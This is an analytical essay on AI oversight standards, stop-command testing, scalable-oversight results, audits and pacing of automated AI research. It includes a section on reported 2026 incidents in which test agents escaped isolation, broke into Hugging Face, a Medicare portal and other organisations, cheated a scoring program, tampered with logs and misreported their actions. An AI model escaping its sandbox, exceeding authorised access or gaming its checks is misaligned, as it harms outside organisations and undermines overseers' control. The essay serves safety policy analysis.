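A few successful trials prove little about how reliably an agent obeys stop commands. If it obeys all of n independent commands, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand times therefore takes about 3,000 commands without a failure.

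A test result applies only to the conditions tested. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Astra was about thirty times as likely to attack outside projects when its instructions were less explicit, so a laboratory that tried only the more explicit instructions would have greatly underestimated the risk. A standard would have to specify a range of instructions, and testers would have to keep some of them secret.

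Whether an agent can be corrected is harder to test than whether it can be stopped. An agent might accept a new instruction and then return to its old goal when it detects no monitoring. A tester could change the instructions halfway through a long task and check the agent's behavior hours later, but still wouldn't know what the agent would do after a week.

### When the overseer is weaker

Human oversight also has to work when the AI system is more capable than the person or program overseeing it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight gets worse as this gap grows. They treated it as a contest between language models, in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to prevent it. They rated the models with Elo scores, which chess players also use:

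chance that the weaker side wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

Two equal players each have a 50% chance of winning, while a player rated 400 points lower than their opponent has about a 9% chance. A model's rating in a particular contest can differ from its general rating, so the group ran four contests to see how the two are related. Skill in a contest generally rose with general ability, except among the weakest models, which could not do the task, and the strongest, for which further ability made no difference.

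They then estimated how well a chain of overseers would work. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which, if it passes, checks a stronger one still. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these success rates:

| Contest | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden opponents | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden backdoor in code | 10.0% |
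| War games | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for larger gaps. A chain of overseers does not solve the problem, because each link adds another chance of failure. Suppose an overseer beats an equally able opponent 95% of the time. By the Elo formula, it would beat an opponent rated 400 points higher 66% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps raises the overall success rate to 73%, but splitting it into four raises it to only 70%.

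These percentages do not predict how often control would fail in practice, because the contests are artificial and real overseers could also limit an agent's permissions or undo its actions. For standards, the direction of the result matters more than the exact figures. A certificate stating that people or trusted models can oversee a system should also state how capable the overseer was relative to that system, and should expire when a more capable model replaces the system. The large difference in results between debate and the other contests also suggests that the method of oversight deserves as much attention as the presence of an overseer.

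### Who checks that developers comply

Frontier models have no harmonized standards of their own, and by October 2026 the European Commission had not requested any. It refers developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which they can sign and use to show compliance. According to the European Parliament, signing doesn't bring the presumption of conformity that following a harmonized standard would. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, but companies that don't sign must still obey the EU AI Act.

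Part of the Code works like a management standard. Commitment 8 requires a developer to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who provides support and monitoring, and who provides assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). These people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power for the job. An inspector can check that the positions and budgets exist, but this does not show whether the model follows instructions.

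Auditors could check more if they had access to the model and the company's records. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit justifies. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

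Even the best audits therefore cannot yet rule out false records or a hidden training run. Brundage and colleagues also propose ways to keep auditors independent, including disclosure of financial ties, limits on shopping for a friendly firm, and a public-interest body to audit the auditors. Aviation shows why independence matters. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people.

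Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, requires annual audits. A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models, since a developer may release several new models between audits.

OpenAI has proposed safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These could be fitted more closely to a particular model. To argue that people can stop an agent, a developer might have to show that they would notice a problem in time, that the stop command would reach every copy, that the agent would not resist, and that stopping it would leave things in a safe state. If each of these four claims independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 81%. Setting out the claims separately lets a reviewer see where the evidence is weakest.

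The same flexibility lets a developer build an argument for a conclusion it has already reached. Britain had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft before one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people responsible for the safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe. A regulator would need enough expertise to find flaws in the argument and the power to reject it.

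President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Unless the six companies' auditors use the same standard, a clean report on one company may not mean the same thing as a clean report on another.

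### Usable standards or compute lines

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has accused safety advocates of failing to write usable standards. Yo Shavit, who has also worked at OpenAI, has defended compute thresholds.

Achiam's criticism is partly right. The AI Act created an opportunity to set exact requirements for human oversight, but more than three years after the Commission's request there is still only a draft. The criticism is too broad if it covers all safety work, since RAND's security levels and the draft SL5 standard specify in some detail which attackers developers should stop and how. Better drafting by advocates would also not have prevented all of the European delays, because committees have to reach consensus and researchers don't yet know how to measure whether a capable system will accept correction.

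A compute threshold avoids most of these difficulties, because lawmakers can write it in one sentence and developers can calculate before training whether they will cross it. Outsiders might eventually be able to check whether a developer crossed it, too. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save copies of a model's weights, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's account of its training.

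A compute threshold can only determine which models face further duties, and someone still has to specify those duties. More than a year after Europe's threshold took effect, developers of models above it had to test them and reduce their risks, but there was still no harmonized standard for doing either. Standards writers could begin with whether an agent stops when told to, since a laboratory can already give an agent 3,000 stop commands and count how many it obeys.

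## Would these rules have prevented the AI incidents of 2026?

An agent that obeys every stop command can still do harm if nobody knows it needs stopping. Between April and July 2026, AI models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of at least five outside organizations, and the developers found out days or months later. In September, OpenAI withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the results of its own tests. Lawmakers wrote their rules on frontier AI with companies like these in mind, so the cases are a reasonable test of what the rules can do.

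### What happened

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never intended to release. It had switched off their usual safeguards to measure their full abilities, and it ran them in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The prototype did most of what followed. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began getting past the isolation on July 8 and looked for answers to their test on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories.

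*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the agents' behavior, which the three outside researchers studied at OpenAI for a total of six days. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, according to Greenblatt's summary. Within four hours, they worked out a way to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

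Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to the hacking test. They advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and let testing resume on July 7, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

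The alert that led OpenAI to act came on July 19, six days after the break-in ended, and concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems. By then Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and published an account without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected that activity to the attack on July 20.

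OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a model had broken into a real organization in six of them. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

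The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 reached several hundred rows of a company's data and continued even after writing in its reasoning that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic could contact only two of the three affected organizations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

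The Australian breach also came to light through a search of old records. On June 18, an unreleased OpenAI model was researching medical spending during a test. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer. OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12 but did not tell the government until September 10, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The model obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

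GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one of the four cases in which the developer caught the problem before a model broke into anyone else's systems. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests showed the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking. OpenAI had made the model more persistent on difficult tasks, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within bounds. On September 28, the company said it had shelved the release planned for October.

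| Question | Hugging Face, July | Anthropic's tests, from April | Medicare portal, June | GPT-6.1 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the model above the compute thresholds? | Very probably | Very probably | Probably, though it was an unreleased model | Very probably |
| Were its weights secure? | No reported theft, but agents gained control of some OpenAI research systems | No model copied itself out, according to Anthropic | No reported theft | No reported theft |
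| Had a capability test flagged the risk? | The break-in happened during one | The break-ins happened during them | None reported | Tests of behavior did |
| Did a law or standard apply? | Doubtful for internal tests under EU law; possibly California's reporting duty | Doubtful for internal tests | Doubtful under EU law; Australia had no dedicated AI safety law | Most duties to test and publish start at release |
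| What detected the problem? | Hugging Face, then an alert at OpenAI | A review of old test records | A review of old test records | Tests before release |
| What stopped it? | Hugging Face contained it, and OpenAI later ended the tests | One model stopped itself, a software registry removed another's package, and nobody interrupted the third | Nothing reported at the time | OpenAI's decision not to release the model |

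### What compute, weights and test scores missed

Compute thresholds served their limited purpose of identifying the right developers. OpenAI describes its prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. If David Sacks's figure for the leading models is about right, a model of that size would be far above every threshold now in law.

No one could have used training compute to predict which tests would go wrong, because Anthropic's models had the same training compute in the six runs that ended in a break-in as in the other 141,000. The runs differed in the network connection, the instructions and what the model did when it reached a real system.

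Weight security protects against a different danger, the theft of the model's weights. In these incidents, the model could send commands to other people's computers without its weights being moved. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a terabyte of weights for months would barely slow a few pages of commands.

The July incident showed that a developer's own agents can threaten the security of its model weights. The agents gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI and credentials for other internal services. Security plans usually treat this kind of access as an insider threat, but here the insider was a model under test. OpenAI then had trouble keeping track of its copies of the model. Staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models and locked down the weights, but on July 29 they found another version still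 in use.

Capability tests contributed to the danger in two of the cases. Testing a model with its safeguards switched off is safe only if the isolation works, and it becomes more dangerous as models get better at hacking. OpenAI has also reported that a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's environment let models reach the public internet, much as happened at Anthropic.

A high capability threshold can also miss break-ins that take little skill. OpenAI's Critical level, which it assigned to GPT-6 Astra in September, concerns attacks on well-defended systems. Anthropic's models broke in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A model far below the threshold could break into any organization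 with similarly weak defenses.

The tests that held back GPT-6.1 Astra were useful because they measured the model's behavior. A score for hacking ability would not have shown that the model misreported its own actions.

### The law before release

Stijn Huijts of the law firm Geradin Partners argues that the EU AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release. On his reading, the Act's duties for the largest models may offer little protection against dangers that arise during development.

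The Act's wording supports the same conclusion. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. A hacking test that reaches the internet by accident probably doesn't meet that definition.

The exemption may still be narrower than it looks. A developer must notify the Commission once it learns that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also commit to managing risks throughout a model's life, including development, but the code is a means of complying with the Act and can't extend it to exempt models. OpenAI also sells GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, so lawyers could dispute whether an internal test of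 that model comes "before" release. Even if the exemption didn't apply, the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, after all the break-ins.

California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But most of the kinds of incident they must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any of these in the 2026 cases. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face case might qualify, since Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs, but Anthropic's cases probably wouldn't.

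In Australia, the first written briefing to the responsible minister described the Medicare breach as "low impact", with no regulatory implications. The government has since been considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents and examining whether the breach broke existing law. It plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

Federal rules for internal models are still a proposal in the United States. Dario Amodei's plan, published on November 30, would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams. It would also place independent evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's. Such an evaluator might have seen the warning signs at OpenAI in May. OpenAI's own employees did see them, so an evaluator would also need a direct way to reach someone with the power to stop the tests.

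### How quickly somebody would have had to act

A later case at OpenAI shows how long it can take people to notice a problem and halt the system. On September 20 an agent in training got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had added more safeguards.

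A response that fast would probably have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because agents first reached the internet about three days before they broke into the company's production systems. It would have been too slow in Australia, where the agent turned to the Medicare portal and broke in between about 4 and 5 a.m. local time. It would also have been too slow for the package that Mythos 5 published, which ran on all 15 systems within about an hour.

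Those faster cases needed precautions that worked without waiting for a person. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before its tests could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, and that clearer instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have helped. The Medicare agent could not be isolated because it needed the internet for its research. OpenAI would have had to restrict what the agent could do on the sites it visited, or block it automatically when it tried to get around a refusal.

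A technical standard could require such precautions, and a laboratory could check some of them. For example, an inspector could try to reach the internet from the test machines before each hacking test. A management standard might have helped with OpenAI's earlier failures, which were partly about who passed a warning to whom. But naming a person with the authority to stop a test would not have been enough on June 27, when the staff on call looked at the alert and let the test continue. The standard would also have to specify which alerts automatically stop a test until someone explains them.

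Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and testing, and that unexpected contact with the internet triggers an alarm. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than the 84 days it took in the Medicare case, but the alarm didn't prevent the hack.

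### How much four cases can prove

Four incidents with limited damage are weak evidence about how often AI systems get out of control. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", and that the portal was an old system that held no personal records. Only about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed ended in a break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic also say the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked this behavior. If they are right, we can learn more from these incidents about careless testing than about the models people use every day.

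OpenAI's review covers billions of runs, so even a failure rate of one in ten million would produce hundreds of cases. The company has already notified more than 100 organizations of security incidents involving its agents. The review costs more than $500,000 a day and uses about 7,000 GPUs.

The limited damage is not very reassuring, because it depended partly on what the agents were trying to do. At Hugging Face they were trying to get answers to a test, but in under 13 hours they went from running code on one part of the system to administrator control across several clusters. Agents with a more harmful goal could have used the same access. One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. Even one escape proves that isolation can fail, though these cases can't establish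 how likely the next one is.

A stronger defense of the existing approach is that disclosure worked. Hugging Face published its account on July 16, OpenAI followed on July 21, and Anthropic reported its own incidents on July 30. OpenAI then found the Medicare breach during its wider review, and Kwon agreed that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered.

The companies attribute this chain to one another's disclosures, and Kwon described OpenAI's notifications as "voluntary actions". Voluntary disclosure was also slow when the news was embarrassing. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the breach after documenting it. It discussed another incident, involving a German wiki, only after Reuters had reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. New York's 72-hour reporting rule will be much stricter, though a breach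 as small as the Medicare one might not have to be reported. Kwon said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting.

Incident reports also have to explain why a model misbehaved, or developers may fix the network and leave the cause in place. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehavior to the training that produced it and check whether the planned remedies would work. It says a full investigation could take weeks or months, longer than the six days the outside team spent at OpenAI.

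GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that thresholds can lead to restraint. OpenAI gave up a planned product because the model failed to meet the company's standard for behavior. But OpenAI set that standard itself, as it did its cyber threshold, and could lower it. The decision also concerned only the model's release. A company can keep using a model it withholds from customers, and the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare both began with models OpenAI had not released.

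## Can the limits keep up when AI does AI research?

A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to help build the next one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). AI systems also increasingly help design experiments and analyze the results. If they speed up AI progress, all five conditions for a working limit become harder to meet.

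If AI sped up AI research, training compute would more quickly become a less reliable guide to a model's danger. If training methods become ten times more efficient each year, then in three years a model trained with 10^23 FLOP can match one trained with 10^26 today. If methods improved twice as fast, by a hundredfold a year, this would take 18 months.

Outsiders would also find it harder to measure the work. Thousands of agents writing code run inference, which looks much like serving customers, and their small experiments may never come near a compute threshold. Most legal duties to test and publish do not apply at that stage. Enforcement depends on people who know what the agents are doing, and some of them have stopped looking closely. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

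Regulators would also have less time to revise their rules. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The EU took three years and five months to produce one harmonized standard.

### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research Claude does. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, it was at least a collaborator. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so any bias in how they judge Claude's work would carry over into the index. Bodkin and colleagues add that a person can approve a result without understanding it.

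A company that automates a quarter of its research does not necessarily progress much faster. In June, human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company described this as an example of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall gain from speeding up part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

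Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the overall speed, AI would have to do at least half of the work instantly. This is only a rough guide, because it treats Anthropic's index as a share of working time and leaves out tasks on which Claude only helps. But it is consistent with Anthropic's finding that it has not seen a sustained twofold speed-up.

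Evidence on the pace of progress is mixed. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reports that Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend line, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. An acceleration that began in the summer might not have been visible by then. IFP also describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23%. That is impressive, but the company could score the result, and much research consists of deciding what is worth trying when no such score exists.

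In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues distinguish feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration. A feedback loop exists whenever a technology helps to improve itself, as computers have done for decades. Self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to speed up its own progress without any growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. They judge that today's feedback loops have not reached that point.

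Suppose a 10% improvement in AI leads to research that yields another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains would shrink toward zero and add up to about 20%. If each improvement instead led to a larger one, progress would keep accelerating. Even fully automating AI research does not guarantee acceleration, because good ideas may get harder to find or experiments may have to wait for chips.

### What companies could report

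Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures. Some track how much research AI does, while others track the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap because agents produce more work to check and researchers who no longer write code lose the knowledge to check it. It can also narrow the gap because agents leave detailed logs and AI tools can help with reviews.

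These are six of the measures:

| Measure | What it could show | How hard it is to collect |
|---|---|---|
| How a company divides its compute | A shift toward agents working inside the company | Fairly easy, and outsiders can make estimates |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Chips replacing researchers | Fairly easy |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | How much authority people have handed over | Fairly easy, but needs regular updates |
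| Attempts by AI to subvert research | How much oversight the systems need | Harder, because the company must define and detect such attempts |
| Tests with a model told to sabotage research | Whether the company's monitoring would catch it | Hard, because the test needs a realistic copy of the company's systems |
| Defects in AI-made work, by level of review | Which errors get past people | Hardest |

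Any one of these figures can be misleading on its own. For example, spending on chips might rise because chips became more expensive. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. They would be more worried if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also increased. Companies could report sensitive figures to the government in confidence, and the government could publish totals for the industry.

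So far, none of these measures has a level at which a company must slow down. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI publish some similar figures but have not proposed levels that would trigger limits. They suggest testing the researchers instead. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to the training method, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. At least one of them must thoroughly understand each part of the design and how the code behaves. They don't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can.

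If the team failed, it would have to stop that work, and any release that depended on it, until it could pass. Repeated failures would suspend its permission to release anything. A rule like this could stay valid longer than a FLOP threshold, because it limits research to a pace that people can follow, whatever methods the researchers use. But auditors can examine only a sample of the work, and a team could fully understand a change and still be wrong about whether it is safe.

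### Making a new model wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei proposed a more direct limit, a waiting period during which a much more capable new model could not help build its successors. This is one of five principles he set out for federal law. The other four are risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with roughly an employee's access, and a government power to block models.

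This principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei thinks is not possible yet but may be soon. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety research.

The rule limits how quickly one improvement can lead to another. Suppose model A helps build model B, which then helps build model C. If each model has to wait 90 days before it can help build the next, about four such steps fit in a year. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 14-day wait allows 26. A company that produces a much better model twice a year would barely notice the 14-day rule, but one that could produce a better model every week would have to slow down a lot. Research would continue with older models during the wait.

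Lifland (2026) estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors a much longer slowdown. In the group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain and assume that the rule applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could avoid it by improving its model in many small steps, unless the law counted those steps together.

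Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's decision to move the start of its next model's training from November to January will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company's research continues in the meantime.

The mathematician Olle Häggström called the 14-day commitment inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous levels of ability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Two weeks is much longer than the three days Apollo Research had to test GPT-6 Astra, but METR thinks a full investigation of a model's misbehavior could take weeks or months. The experiment may be most useful for showing whether a company can enforce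 such a rule on its own staff.

Checking compliance would require the date training ended and a record of every job the new model did afterward. Embedded evaluators could look at those records if they had the access Amodei describes. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, companies have so far not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

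The exemption for safety research is also hard to police. An agent that finds errors in training data could make a model more honest and more capable at the same time. If the company decides which purpose counts, it can start using the new model immediately and call the work safety research.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, objects to the regulator's power. Freedom Bunker quotes Le Pogam's complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. An agency that can extend a wait indefinitely could favor one company over another. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that risk but would also slow the agency.

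### Capping the compute for research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of its computing power that a company uses to make its models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% of the company's computing power goes to serving customers. The limit would apply to research by people as well as by AI, and it would cover thousands of small experiments as easily as one large training run.

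The company would log every job on its chips, recording who owned it, which chips it used and for how long. The log would also link each agent to any experiments it launched, so an auditor could trace the work. The same records could also be used to enforce a waiting period. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs into categories with the help of AI, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would verify the totals.

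Dean and Larsen count any research that makes models more capable toward the cap, even if it also makes them safer. This prevents developers from using safety benefits as an excuse to exempt capability research, but it could discourage useful safety research that happens to make a model more capable. They admit that they have no crisp definition of capability research and that many cases are borderline.

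Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capability research. The company would pick them in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute used by all projects classified this way went to capability research, 30 picks would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. At 2%, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognize the misclassified project from the company's own description.

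Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They are especially worried about research done on chips outside the company's accounts and about misclassified projects, since both can happen without an outright lie. A company could also hide research in traffic from customers whose conversations it has agreed not to store, because an auditor cannot read them.

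They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20% could really be using 26%, almost a third more than the cap allows.

A fixed limit on research's share of compute would also lose its effect as companies bought more chips. Cutting that share from 66% to 20% reduces research compute 3.3-fold. If a company's total compute grew 3.4-fold a year, which is one estimate of the growth rate for AI worldwide, its research compute would return to the original amount within a year. Better methods would also make each hour of that compute more productive. Regulators would have to lower the share regularly or cap the amount of compute instead.

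In August, Dean and Larsen had joined Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in suggesting another way to separate the two kinds of research. Under one option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Research would count as safety research only if its code and results were public, with limited exceptions. Auditors would not need to judge a project's purpose, because a company would have little reason to use the safety share for capability research worth keeping secret if rivals could read the results. The drawback is that a discovery useful for both safety and capabilities would reach every competitor, including foreign ones.

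The same group also considered barring companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after it finished training, a wait at least three times as long as Amodei's. As an eventual ideal, it suggested limiting risk itself, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. That limit would still allow a risk of about 11% over a year, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that risk. Lifland has since argued against relying on risk assessments for now and prefers capping compute to blocking models whose capabilities outgrow their safeguards.

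### Setting the thresholds in advance

IFP does not think the evidence justifies slowing research yet. Its report responds to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, to write guidelines now on which kinds of automated research pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of the thresholds, officials would consider moving compute and staff from that research to safety work, stronger public defenses or products based on existing models.

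This could appeal both to people who expect automation to stall and to people who expect rapid progress. The first group can accept a limit they think will never apply, and the second gets a plan before it is needed. IFP says that research paced this way might still advance much faster than it does today.

Most of what officials would measure is undecided. The guidelines could cover a model's abilities, the level of risk and the amount of human oversight, and they would recommend how to divide resources between capability and safety research. IFP wants CAISI to do the checking, with at least $84 million a year and staff placed inside the companies. Developers would publish more about how they automate research, but IFP opposes legally requiring them to disclose most of these figures. Even with a carefully chosen threshold, the government could therefore lack the data to know that a company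 had crossed it.

Choosing the threshold may be harder than IFP suggests. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Many doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, a limit on the share of code that AI writes would be easy to check but would reveal little about whether progress was getting out of control.

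Waiting for a threshold also uses up time. If a company needed a month to report its figures and officials needed three more to decide, a developer that produced a better model every month would have produced four more before officials acted. IFP's plan would work only if officials had chosen their response beforehand and could apply it within days.

### What a rival gains by going faster

A company that limits itself gives its competitors an advantage. If Anthropic waits 14 days and a rival does not, the rival gets two extra weeks of research from each new model. According to Amodei, leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

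The companies cannot easily solve this by agreeing to slow down together. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that US antitrust law could treat such a deal as competitors restricting output. Existing exemptions protect only part of such a deal, so the companies would need help from the government.

A federal law could bind all of them, and one looks more likely after the November elections, though still difficult to pass. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* suggests that the 60 Senate votes needed to pass an AI bill are within reach. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. With 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

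No American law would bind developers in China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, while Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the gap could grow to nine. Lifland estimates that if Chinese developers did not slow down at all, a 60-to-90-day wait could use up three and a half to five months of the American lead by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. That would leave one to three and a half months of the lead ChinaTalk estimates.

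The American lead would probably shrink by less than this, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. They train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. Without this help, ChinaTalk estimates, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. Slower American progress would give them less to copy. A cap on research compute would also shrink the lead by less than the size of the cut suggests, since each step up in ability takes several times as much compute as the last. A secret Chinese breakthrough or the theft of an American model's weights would invalidate these estimates.

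Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. But in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down, and getting no clear answer.

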